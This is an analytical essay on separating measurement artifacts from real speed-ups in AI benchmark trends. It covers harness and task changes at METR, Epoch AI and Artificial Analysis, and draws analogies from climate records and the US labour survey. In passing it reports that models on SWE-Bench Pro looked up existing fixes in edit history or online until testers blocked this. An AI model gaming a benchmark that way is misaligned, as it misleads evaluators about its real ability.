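Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that changed only the computing resources. One Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models solve by typing commands, under six resource settings, from the benchmark's exact specification to no limit. The score rose by 6 percentage points. Up to three times the specification, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points but the score rose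 by almost 4, because the model could install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. Other Anthropic models also did better with more resources. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

Stricter test software can lower scores. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, hid the projects' edit history and restricted internet access on SWE-Bench Pro because models had been looking up the fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

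### A switch worth five months of progress

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 10 points a year, with a new record every six months. From the fourth record on, the testers use a new harness that adds 4 points to any model's score.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old harness throughout | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| New harness, no old models re-run | 30 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 54 | 59 |
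| New harness, only record 3 re-run | 30 | 35 | 44 | 49 | 54 | 59 |
| New harness, all old models re-run | 34 | 39 | 44 | 49 | 54 | 59 |

Four points is 0.4 years of growth, or about five months. If ten benchmarks grow at this rate and use the same harness, all ten jump by five months of progress when the harness changes. The jump shifts only the level, but a single straight line fitted to the second row rises by 12.1 points a year, so an analyst who doesn't allow for a jump will find faster growth. Re-running every model removes the jump, while re-running only the latest old model moves it back six months, to a date when nobody changed the software.

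In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified tests, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran only key models, and its default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade, which avoids a false jump but shortens the series.

In practice, changing the scaffold rarely raises every model's score by the same amount. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a scaffold that offers only a command line with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the smallest version, nano's, from 37.4% to 52.1%. GPT-5.4's lead over nano shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6. If older models benefit from a better scaffold as much as small ones do, re-running them with one would make past progress look slower.

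Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that tests each model with several scaffolds. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold improved every model, but on GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching scaffolds raised some models' scores and lowered others. Only a change like the one on ScienceAgentBench would make many models' scores jump together.

A critic in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR misses real progress because it doesn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex. METR tested both in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's usual scaffold in 50.7% of resampled datasets, no better than chance, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. These results probably differ from the CAIS result because Codex was replacing a scaffold far more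 elaborate than a bare command line. METR's scaffold for GPT-5 already generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one. The critic may still be right about everyday use, since people usually work with these products interactively, while METR's tasks allow no human help.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR changed its tasks and its software at the same time in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one.

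For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but the exponential growth rate rose by 26%, since 165/131 is 1.26. The estimated yearly growth in horizons rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

METR lists both an old and a new horizon for these seven models:

| Model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
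|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, which makes the trend line on a logarithmic chart steeper. A 30% rise in every horizon would have moved the line up without changing its slope. The fitted horizon doubles every 174 days with the seven old values and every 138 days with the seven new ones. That is again 26% faster growth, so it doesn't matter much that METR's two trends include different models.

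Nearly three quarters of this tilt comes from the two versions of GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the later version's 5-minute loss is about twice as large as GPT-5's 76-minute gain.

A change of tasks can easily tilt the trend because different tasks determine its two ends. Under the simplified formula h/(h + t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length, a model with a 4-minute horizon passes an eight-hour task 0.8% of the time, and one with a 4-hour horizon passes it 33% of the time. If the new eight-hour tasks are only as hard as typical four-hour ones, the weak model's success rate rises to 1.6%, but the strong model's rises to 50%, which makes its horizon look longer. The weak model's horizon depends on tasks of a few minutes, which can have separate errors.

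The human times for the longest tasks are a possible source of such errors. METR had measured them for six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite, but for only five of the 31 in the new one, and the rest are estimates. Adding long tasks made the results more precise, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

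The new doubling time lies within the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The interval covers the results METR might get with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their results should differ by less than the interval allows.

The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For that calculation, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Lowering GPT-4's estimate alone makes the trend flatter before 2023 and steeper afterwards. A chart that joins the two versions therefore bends upward more sharply around GPT-4, even though no model has changed.

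### Separating the tasks from the software

A bridge run can show how much of the change came from the software. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 |

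Horizons grow by multiplication, so the right average is the geometric mean. The natural logarithms of the five ratios have a mean of −0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.27, which gives a standard error of 0.27/√5, or 0.12. With five models, the 95% interval is the mean ± 2.78 standard errors, or −0.40 to 0.27. Converted back to ratios, the geometric mean is 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.31.

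This makes it unlikely that Inspect shortened horizons by more than a third on average, or lengthened them by more than about 31%. If horizons double every 131 days, these limits are equivalent to losing 76 days of progress or gaining 51. An average effect of 10% or 20% in either direction remains possible. METR would need around 30 models, more than twice as many as it re-estimated, to narrow the interval to about 10% either way.

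The comparison is more precise than the published intervals for single models suggest. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon on Vivaria, for example, runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes, but much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same on both sides of a bridge. The rest is mostly random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores from single runs on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points with nothing changed. A bridge that runs one model once could therefore miss the 4-point effect in the invented example.

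The average ratio also doesn't show whether the software changed the trend's slope. A line fitted to the five ratios by release date suggests that Inspect favours newer models, by enough to shorten a 165-day doubling time to about 136 days. But the 95% interval is 105 to 193 days, so the software may instead have made growth look slower. The effect may depend on the developer rather than the release date. GPT-4o and o3, the two OpenAI models, did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR suspects that they are sensitive to its prompts and scaffold.

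METR ran three of the models on the new tasks in both systems as well, so their horizons, in minutes, are known for all four combinations:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the old tasks and the old software, o3's horizon is 10 times GPT-4o's. Changing only the software raises the ratio to 13, changing only the tasks raises it to 19, and changing both raises it to 24. On a logarithmic scale, the tasks account for about three quarters of the increase. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o's horizon is rounded to whole minutes, but it agrees with METR's conclusion that the software's share was relatively small.

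### Models that nobody can re-run

A bridge requires access to the old models, which outside testers lose when a company withdraws them. This mostly affects the early end of a trend, where the two GPT-4 versions caused most of the tilt. METR tested the first version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before losing access to the models, but only on Vivaria, so the 35% fall for that GPT-4 version can't be due to Inspect. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would need significant changes to the scaffold before they could use its tools, and the scaffold would then differ between models.

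Testers can prevent some of this by running the same models on both the old and new systems before they retire the old one. Models with downloadable weights are useful here because no company can withdraw a saved copy.

Some changes don't require new runs. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by what testers must do with old results. If the first number changes, they must run the models again, for example because the tasks or time limits differ. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old scores still stand. A withdrawn model can't be run again, so it can be scored on the new version only if the first number stays the same.

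METR made a correction of this easier kind in March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's curve-fitting had included a penalty term by mistake. According to a summary of the note, removing the term shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. This tilted the trend slightly back toward slower growth. METR could apply the correction to old and new models alike because it only had to recalculate from the saved results.

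### Version changes of the Artificial Analysis index

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which it revises often. In January 2026, version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

Two later revisions show the difference between new graders and new tasks. In August, the company replaced the models that grade answers on three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models' scores changed by less than a point and that the largest change was 2.7 points. In September, the company replaced several of the tests themselves. The table compares scores published between June and August with those on version 4.3, from September. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, including its June and July announcements,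 except for some of the earlier ones, which come from Willison (2026).

| Model | June to August | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 |

All six models scored lower on the new version, but the three weaker ones lost more. The gap between Opus 5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro widened from 21 points to 25, so a trend from weaker to stronger models would look steeper on the new version. The best score fell from 63 in August to 53 in September, although the two models that reached 53 were better than Opus 5. A frontier series that mixed the two versions would have stayed at 63 and would not have shown the improvement.

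Artificial Analysis avoids mixing versions by publishing current scores on a single version, but this can leave out older models. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of open models, found that on 2 November only 15 of the 87 models with an Artificial Analysis page had a total score on version 5.0. Raschka (2026) therefore stores the version and date with every score.

Fast progress prompts evaluators to change their tests, so a change of method and a real speed-up are likely to fall close together. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that it had held back updates to keep its index stable during major model launches, then brought some forward in September because the frontier was moving so quickly. METR likewise added long tasks because models were outgrowing its suite. A change of method near a break therefore doesn't prove that the break is an artifact.

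### Evaluators that share a framework

Since METR's move, it and Epoch AI both use Inspect and an add-on, Inspect-SWE, that runs Claude Code and Codex. Another framework, Harbor, runs both Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the Center for AI Safety's tests on SWE-Bench Pro.

Sharing software removes some accidental differences between evaluators, and when one of them finds a fault, all can benefit from the repair. For example, the Center for AI Safety discovered that models could find existing fixes in a project's edit history or on the internet, and it contributed its repairs to Harbor.

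A shared fault can move several evaluators' series together. Epoch AI reports that a service connecting testers to many hosts failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting to one host of gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Everyone who used that route would have measured the same low score at high effort, and the same jump after a repair.

Sharing a framework doesn't make two evaluators' results identical, because each still chooses its own tasks, prompts, scaffolds and limits. METR picks a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of development tasks. Many updates have no noticeable effect. Epoch AI expected no change in scores when it upgraded Inspect on 13 February 2026, the day after its major SWE-bench upgrade. It records the two upgrades under separate version numbers, so an analyst can tell which scores came before each one. If METR and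 Epoch AI install the same faulty update months apart, their scores should also shift months apart, provided that each dates its scores by when it ran the test. This gap disappears on a chart that uses the models' release dates.

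## Tests that separate an artifact from a real change

An outlier release, saturation, contamination, a new inclusion rule and a new harness can all produce the same chart as a real change in AI, but each has consequences that the others lack. For example, if a new harness raised the scores, old models should also score higher when testers rerun them with it. If only the newer models improved, the old models' scores should stay about the same.

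| Cause | Which series move | When they break | Does the break last? | Old models, re-tested now | Series the cause can't affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier release | All that include the model | On the model's release date | Until the old trend catches up | Same scores | Other developers' models keep to trend |
| Saturation | Tests near their ceiling, which flatten | When leading models approach the ceiling | Until harder tests replace them | Same scores, but harder tests show steady progress | Tests far from their ceiling keep to trend |
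| Contamination | Public tests with leaked questions | On release of the first models trained on the leak | Yes, as a level shift | Contaminated models do worse on rewritten questions, older ones don't | Private tests keep to trend |
| Inclusion rule | Series from one database | When the rule changed, or at the earliest release date it covers | As long as the rule applies | Same scores | A fixed set of models keeps to trend |
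| Harness or task change | Series that use the new method | When the method changed | As long as testers keep the method | Scores shift | Series on the old method keep to trend |
| Real change | All that depend on the improved abilities | On release dates | Yes, in later models too | Same scores | These series break too |

No single test separates every artifact from a real change. Re-testing old models reveals when a new harness caused a jump, but it gives the same result for an outlier as for a real change. Several causes can also act at once, so an analyst often has to work out how much of a jump each one explains.

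Deletion tests check for the artifact in the outlier row, and bridge runs check for the one in the harness row. Three other tests compare several series: negative controls, dose–response, and matching the break to a log of method changes.

### Matching the break to a log of method changes

A method log records when testers changed their tasks, software, graders, limits or inclusion rules, and which series each change affected. If a joint break coincides with a logged change to the same series, that change may have caused the break.

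Climate researchers keep such logs because moving a weather station or replacing its thermometer can shift its readings. *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes an algorithm that searches US temperature records for breaks. It found two breaks in the maximum temperatures at Chula Vista, California, and both matched recorded station moves, in January 1982 and April 1985.

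A log also makes small breaks easier to detect because it gives the analyst a specific date to test. Without one, the analyst has to try many dates, and some will look like breaks by chance, so the threshold must be higher. In a 20-point series with a known trend and a step of one standard deviation in the middle, a test of that date alone finds the step 61% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the analyst has to search 15 possible dates and divides the 5% among them, the detection rate falls to about 24%.

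Known dates also help to tell a level shift from a change of slope. Menne and Williams simulated temperature records that contained sudden steps but no trends, and fitted several shapes to the differences between pairs of records. A shape with a trend fitted best 21% of the time when the algorithm had to find the steps itself, but 3% of the time when they supplied the true dates. Steps the algorithm missed looked like gradual change. In the same way, a few small, unrecorded method changes could make growth in an AI series appear to speed up.

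The test is unreliable when the log is long, because a match could easily be a coincidence. From January to September 2026, a log for METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis would have at least seven entries: METR's new task suite and its correction to the curve-fitting, Epoch's two software upgrades in February, and three revisions of the Artificial Analysis index. A break in any of those nine months except May and June would fall in the same month as one of these changes or in a neighbouring month.

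More generally, suppose a log has m entries scattered at random over T months, and any break within w months of an entry counts as a match. A break that has nothing to do with the entries still matches with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 2w/T)^m

With eight entries in four years and a window of three months, this is 66%.

A method change that coincides with a jump is stronger evidence of an artifact if it affected the series that jumped, since a change to METR's tasks can't explain a jump in the Artificial Analysis index. Models released before the method change but first tested after it provide another check. Suppose the testing software changed in July, and a model released in May was first tested in August. The model should score above the old trend if the software raised scores, but on the trend if only models released from July onwards were better. This comparison assumes that late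 testing is unrelated to quality, which is doubtful because evaluators tend to test the strongest models first.

The lack of a match proves little if the log is incomplete.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a series that the suspected artifact can't affect but a real change should. For contamination, it could be a private test on which scores are still well below the maximum. For a new harness, it could be a benchmark that still runs on the old harness.

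In the model of a joint break, each series moves by λ·capability + δ·artifact. A control has a δ of zero, so dividing its movement by its λ gives the change in capability. Suppose a series with λ = 1 and δ = 1 jumps 6 points above its trend, while a control with λ = 0.5 rises 1 point above its own. Capability has risen by 1/0.5, or 2 units, and the other 4 points came from the artifact. A control with a low λ magnifies errors. If chance could have moved this control by a point either way, the estimated rise in capability could be anything from 0 to 4 units.

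A benchmark whose scores hardly changed during years of obvious progress is a poor control, because its scores would probably stay flat during a real speed-up too.

Even a sensitive control can mislead if the real change is narrow. Suppose progress speeds up only in programming, just as testers change the harness for their programming benchmarks. An essay-writing test stays on trend, and the analyst wrongly blames the harness for the whole jump in programming scores. A private programming test on the old harness would be a better control. If it rises above its trend while the essay test does not, the change is real but narrow. If both stay on trend, an artifact is more likely, provided both tests could have detected a change.

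The opposite mistake occurs when the artifact also affects the control in a way the analyst overlooked. If two benchmarks use different harnesses but the same faulty hosting service, fixing the service raises both scores, and the control appears to confirm a real change.

### Dose–response

When the suspected cause affects every series, the analyst may still be able to compare series it affects a little with series it affects a lot. If the cause is real, the more exposed series should show larger breaks. Medical researchers call this pattern a dose–response relationship.

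In this invented example, a tester triples the time limit on four benchmarks, and the next models score above trend on all of them. A benchmark's exposure is the share of its earlier runs that ran out of time.

| Benchmark | Exposure | Jump above trend (units of capability) | Jump predicted by the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| B | 20% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| C | 40% | 5.4 | 5.0 |
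| D | 60% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The line that fits best is

jump = 1.06 + 0.098 × exposure

so each additional 10 percentage points of exposure adds about 1 unit. The jumps average 4.0 units. At the average exposure of 30%, the time limit accounts for 0.098 × 30, or 2.9 units. The other 1.1 units are the jump the line predicts for a benchmark with no exposure, and they may be real progress.

With only four series, the 95% interval is 0.06 to 0.14 for the slope and −0.5 to 2.7 units for the unexplained part. The time limit clearly mattered, but the analyst can't tell whether the models also improved. If real progress had caused the whole jump and raised all four benchmarks equally, the line would have been flat at about 4.

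The method assumes that a benchmark's exposure is unrelated to how strongly it responds to real progress. This could easily be wrong here, because runs that hit a time limit tend to involve long tasks. If the new models were better at long tasks, benchmark D would have risen the most even under the old limit. The analyst can check this against an earlier year when the limit stayed the same. If all four benchmarks gained about the same amount that year, the time limit remains the better explanation. If they gained 1, 3, 5 and 7 units, the jumps follow their usual pattern and are no evidence of an artifact.

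The analyst also has to choose the measure of exposure before looking at the jumps. Four series fall into the predicted order by luck one time in 24, or about 4%, but someone who tries five unrelated measures has a 19% chance that at least one will produce a perfect order. The test doesn't work if every series has the same exposure, because there is then no order to predict.

The jumps should be in units of capability, so that saturation doesn't distort the comparison.

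### What ten to twenty points can show

All three tests require the analyst to recognise a break in a single series, and most AI series are short. The table shows the chance of detecting a step of one standard deviation in the middle of a series when its date is known and the false-alarm rate is 5%. It assumes evenly spaced points, independent errors and known scatter.

| Points in the series | Chance of detection, trend known | Chance of detection, trend estimated from the same points | Step needed for an 80% chance, trend estimated |
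|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 3.6 standard deviations |
| 20 | 61% | 20% | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | Over 99% | 71% | 1.1 standard deviations |

Estimating the trend from the same points roughly doubles the error in the estimated step, because a step in the middle of a series looks much like a steeper line. Climate researchers have far more data, but they often miss small steps too. In simulations with 100 points and five sound neighbouring series for comparison, Menne and Williams correctly identified a step of one standard deviation 91% of the time, but a step of half a standard deviation only 30%.

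Low power matters most for negative controls, where the analyst may treat the lack of a break as a result. A short control series might have a 20% chance of showing a break if the change is real and a 5% chance if it is an artifact. A break would then be four times as likely under a real change as under an artifact, which makes it useful evidence. The chance of seeing no break would be 80% under a real change and 95% under an artifact, so a flat series would be almost no evidence for an artifact, favouring it by a factor of only 1.2.

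It is better to compare the control's interval with the movement a real change would cause. If a real speed-up would raise the control by 3 points, and the estimated rise is 1 point with an interval from −1.5 to 3.5, the data are consistent with both no change and the full 3-point rise.

### The 1945 drop in sea-surface temperature

One well-documented break in climate data came from a change of method. In *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature*, Thompson, Kennedy and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the global average had dropped abruptly by about 0.3°C in 1945. The drop is a prominent part of the slight cooling between about 1940 and 1970, which researchers had tried to explain with physical causes such as sulphate pollution. It became clearer after the team filtered out natural climate variation, and they attributed it to uncorrected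 instrument errors in the sea-surface record.

Land temperatures were the negative control for the mid-century drop in sea temperatures, because a change in how ships measure the water can't affect a thermometer on land. Skeptical Science's *A new twist on mid-century cooling* explains that the drop appears in the sea record but not in the land record. A sudden global cooling should have affected both.

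*Reassessing biases and other uncertainties in sea-surface temperature observations measured in situ* (Kennedy, Rayner and colleagues, 2011) reports a matching change in the source of the data, which switched abruptly from mainly US to mainly British ships. During the war, more than 85% of the average came from water that ships took in to cool their engines, which was typically about 0.2°C too warm when measured. From late 1945 to 1950, 70–80% came from buckets. Many were canvas, and the water in them cooled by evaporation on the way up to the deck.

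A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the drop. If the bucket readings were 0.3°C too cold, the two methods differed by 0.5°C. Shifting 60% of the average from the warmer method to the colder one then lowers it by 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3°C. The assumed bucket error is within the range that Kennedy and colleagues estimate for the mid-1930s, when most readings came from buckets.

Kennedy and colleagues applied larger corrections to sea-surface temperatures in the southern hemisphere, where buckets were more common. That pattern isn't independent evidence of dose–response, because they calculated the corrections from the share of each method. As a better check, they compared a series built almost entirely from bucket readings with one built almost entirely from engine-room readings. The corrections brought the two series closer together.

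The error had survived partly because the log was incomplete. Earlier corrections stopped in 1942 because the mixture of methods was assumed to have hardly changed after that. Kennedy and colleagues reconstructed the mixture from data labels, registers of ships and old instructions to observers. Each time they added a source, the newly identified readings had a different mix of methods from those already identified. They therefore warn against assuming that unlabelled readings resemble labelled ones. The same caution applies to AI scores published without details of the harness.

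Air temperatures measured at sea would have been a bad control. Crews are thought to have read their thermometers indoors at night during the war, because carrying a light on deck was dangerous, and this made the readings too warm. When the war ended, air and water readings could both have fallen for reasons unrelated to the climate, even though they came from different instruments.

How much the sea cooled is still uncertain. Kennedy and colleagues note that if all the wartime readings came from buckets, which they consider unlikely, the true temperature might have been up to half a degree higher than they estimate. Chan and Huybers (2021), in *Correcting observational biases in sea surface temperature observations removes anomalous warmth*, also support the view that the wartime warmth was an artifact, but want more data and records to confirm it.

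The uncorrected series drops sharply in 1945 and then warms until 1975, while the corrected one cools slightly throughout. Thompson and colleagues did not expect the correction to change the trend over the whole century.

*Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (Sippel, Kent and colleagues, 2024) estimates global temperature once from land data and once from sea data. The two estimates agree well except between about 1900 and 1930, when the sea-based one is 0.26°C colder. This gap is well outside the range found in 602 climate simulations, so natural divergence between land and sea is unlikely to explain it. Coastal data and natural archives of past climate also point to an error in the sea record. AI researchers have no comparable simulations of how far two benchmarks can diverge, so they must rely on how closely the benchmarks moved together in the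 past.

### The 1994 redesign of the US labour force survey

A bridge run can itself be biased. In January 1994, the monthly US survey of 60,000 households that measures unemployment adopted a new questionnaire and replaced paper forms with computers. Before the switch, a separate sample of about 12,000 households had answered the new version for 18 months. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb (1994), in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, compared the two surveys for 1993 and found that the unemployment rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the parallel survey (0.45 before rounding, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics). The redesign therefore seemed likely to add about half a point to the official rate without any change in the labour market.

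The survey's staff then swapped the methods. From January to May 1994, the parallel survey used the old questionnaire and the main survey used the new one. If the new method raised the measured unemployment rate, the parallel survey should now have found less unemployment than the main survey. But Polivka and Miller (1998) report in *The CPS after the Redesign* that it still found more.

Let M be the effect of the new method, and P the effect of everything else that made the parallel survey different. The gap between the parallel survey and the main one was

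before the swap: P + M
after the swap: P − M

P is half the sum of the two gaps, and M is half the difference. Polivka and Miller estimated P at 0.41 points and M at 0.079, which implies gaps of about 0.49 and 0.33. M, the effect of the new method, was too small to distinguish from zero. A separate estimate based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims also came to about 0.08. Subtracting the original 0.5 points from the new figures would have replaced a small artifact with a larger one in the opposite direction.

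Supervisors suggested that the parallel survey's rate was higher because its interviewers had fewer households to cover, which gave them more time to follow up on people who hadn't responded. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake if specialists carefully ran the new harness while the old results came from routine tests. Having the same team run both versions, or swapping the versions between teams, would avoid this.

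The swap solves the problem only if M and P stayed the same in both periods. Polivka and Miller tried to relax this assumption, but the estimates became too imprecise to use.

The overall effect was small, but some results within the survey changed a lot. The new method raised measured unemployment among people aged 65 or over by about half, probably in part because retired people were asked directly whether they wanted a job. The share of unemployed people who were returning to the labour market rose by 7.8 percentage points, from about 25%. Similarly, a bridge run could show no change in an AI index even if its component benchmarks changed a lot.

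Cohany and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the new questions from the effect of using computers. The new questionnaire was too complex for paper, and there was no money to test the old one on computers. METR avoided this problem for three models by running both sets of tasks on both software systems.

### Why neighbouring stations miss a shared change

Menne and Williams find faults by subtracting the records of neighbouring stations from one another, which removes most of the weather they share. If station A's readings jump by 1°C, the differences A − B and A − C jump too, but B − C doesn't, so the fault must be at A.

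Now suppose all three stations install the same new thermometer on the same day, and it reads 1°C too high. The differences between stations don't change, so the algorithm finds nothing and the extra degree stays in the record as apparent warming. Menne and Williams acknowledge that their method doesn't work if every station changes on the same date. In the mid- and late 1980s, about two thirds of the stations in a large US network switched from liquid-in-glass to electronic thermometers. They switched at nearly the same time, but some stations kept their old thermometers and could be used for comparison.

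Comparing benchmarks in pairs has the same weakness. It can reveal that one benchmark has leaked or has faulty tasks, but not that a new harness has raised all the scores by the same amount. If several series rise and the differences between them stay on trend, the analyst can rule out a fault confined to one series but can't tell a shared artifact from a real change.

Evaluators can prevent some of this by staggering their changes. If they move half of their benchmarks to a new harness in March and the other half in June, an artifact of the new harness should appear on two dates. A real change would appear in both halves at once, as long as the evaluators test the same models on both halves and chart the scores by test date.

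### An order of work

An analyst who sees a joint break today should start with the cheap checks and leave the expensive ones for the explanations that survive.

1. Save the current data, because later vintages may revise them. Write down the date of each break with its uncertainty, and decide whether the claim is about the best available model, one company or the whole field.

2. List the models, tasks, software and rules that the series share, since agreement between the series can't rule out a shared cause.

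3. Delete the most influential model from every series at once and fit the trends again.

4. Look for scores close to a ceiling and for changes of method near the break. Plot the scores by test date as well as release date, and check whether models released before a method change but tested after it are also above trend.

5. Choose the negative controls and the measure of exposure before looking at how those series moved. For each one, write down the movement that a real change and the suspected artifact would cause. Leave out any control that is too noisy to distinguish between the two.

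6. Run old models again under both methods, starting with the strongest ones from just before the break. Use the same team for both versions and repeat each run several times. If the old models are no longer available, compare the methods on newer ones, but don't assume that the effect would have been the same.

7. If an outlier, a lasting level shift and a steeper slope all still fit, calculate what each predicts for the next few comparable releases, and publish those numbers before the models come out.

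8. Estimate the change in level and the change in slope separately, with an interval for each, after subtracting whatever the artifacts explain. A jump of 6 points, of which 4 ± 1 came from a new harness, leaves a real rise of 1 to 3 points.

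## The apparent speed-up of 2024

The ECI and METR's time horizon both start rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, while Gregory Lewis argues that a change in the tests may explain it in both series.

### The evidence for a speed-up

Epoch AI's first study covers 17 records from December 2021 to November 2025. In the best fit to these records, the ECI's growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. In resampled data, 90% of the estimated speed-ups were between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The time horizon's break came six months later, in October 2024.

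There is moderate evidence for a break. The two-line model scored 47.0 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, and a single line scored 50.4. Lower is better, so this is a factor of 5.7 in favour of a break. The Akaike criterion has a lighter penalty and gives a factor of 13.5, but its standard correction for small samples reduces that to about 4. The two-line model also had the better BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets.

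Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data. When all models began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months at a realistic level of noise. When the pace had not changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method detected every real doubling, a detection would raise the odds of a doubling by a factor of only 2.6 (1/0.38), enough to move an observer from 50% to 72%. On the real data, the method estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 for a detection.

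Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared trend shapes by how well they predicted later models, which is a harder test. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Only the WeirdML index showed no speed-up.

Several smoothly accelerating curves fit each series nearly as well, so the change may have been gradual. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a similar problem with the time horizon: four trend shapes fit equally well but imply very different futures. A commenter replies that data going back to 2019 leave only a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve. If progress sped up gradually, a search for two joined lines would still find a break, somewhere near the middle of the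 data. In the ECI study, the midpoint of the period is November 2023, and the ninth of the 17 records dates from May 2024. The April date is therefore weak evidence that a specific event caused a change that spring.

The faster growth has at least lasted. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, 21 months of records by reasoning models follow a line that rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. By the end of August, nearly 12 weeks had passed without a new record, and the best score was 2.7 points below the line, which is within the expected range. The estimate of 6 points a year is less certain because it depends heavily on GPT-4.

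### Lewis's argument for a shared cause

Gregory Lewis's *General capability* offers an explanation in which AI need not have sped up at all. It has five steps:

1. From 2024 on, testers introduced many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.
2. These benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more.
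3. Steady progress therefore looks faster once models reach the newer benchmarks.
4. METR's task suite has a similar join, where short tasks give way to longer ones that also discriminate more sharply. Models reach it at about 25% of the total score.
5. The two series may therefore have bent for the same reason, and their agreement would not confirm that AI sped up.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. His slogan for the shared cause is "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

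The first step is well supported. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 16 came out by October 2022, one in 2023, and 22 from April 2024 onwards. Coding and computer tasks are common among the newer ones, though these also include tests of creative writing and video understanding.

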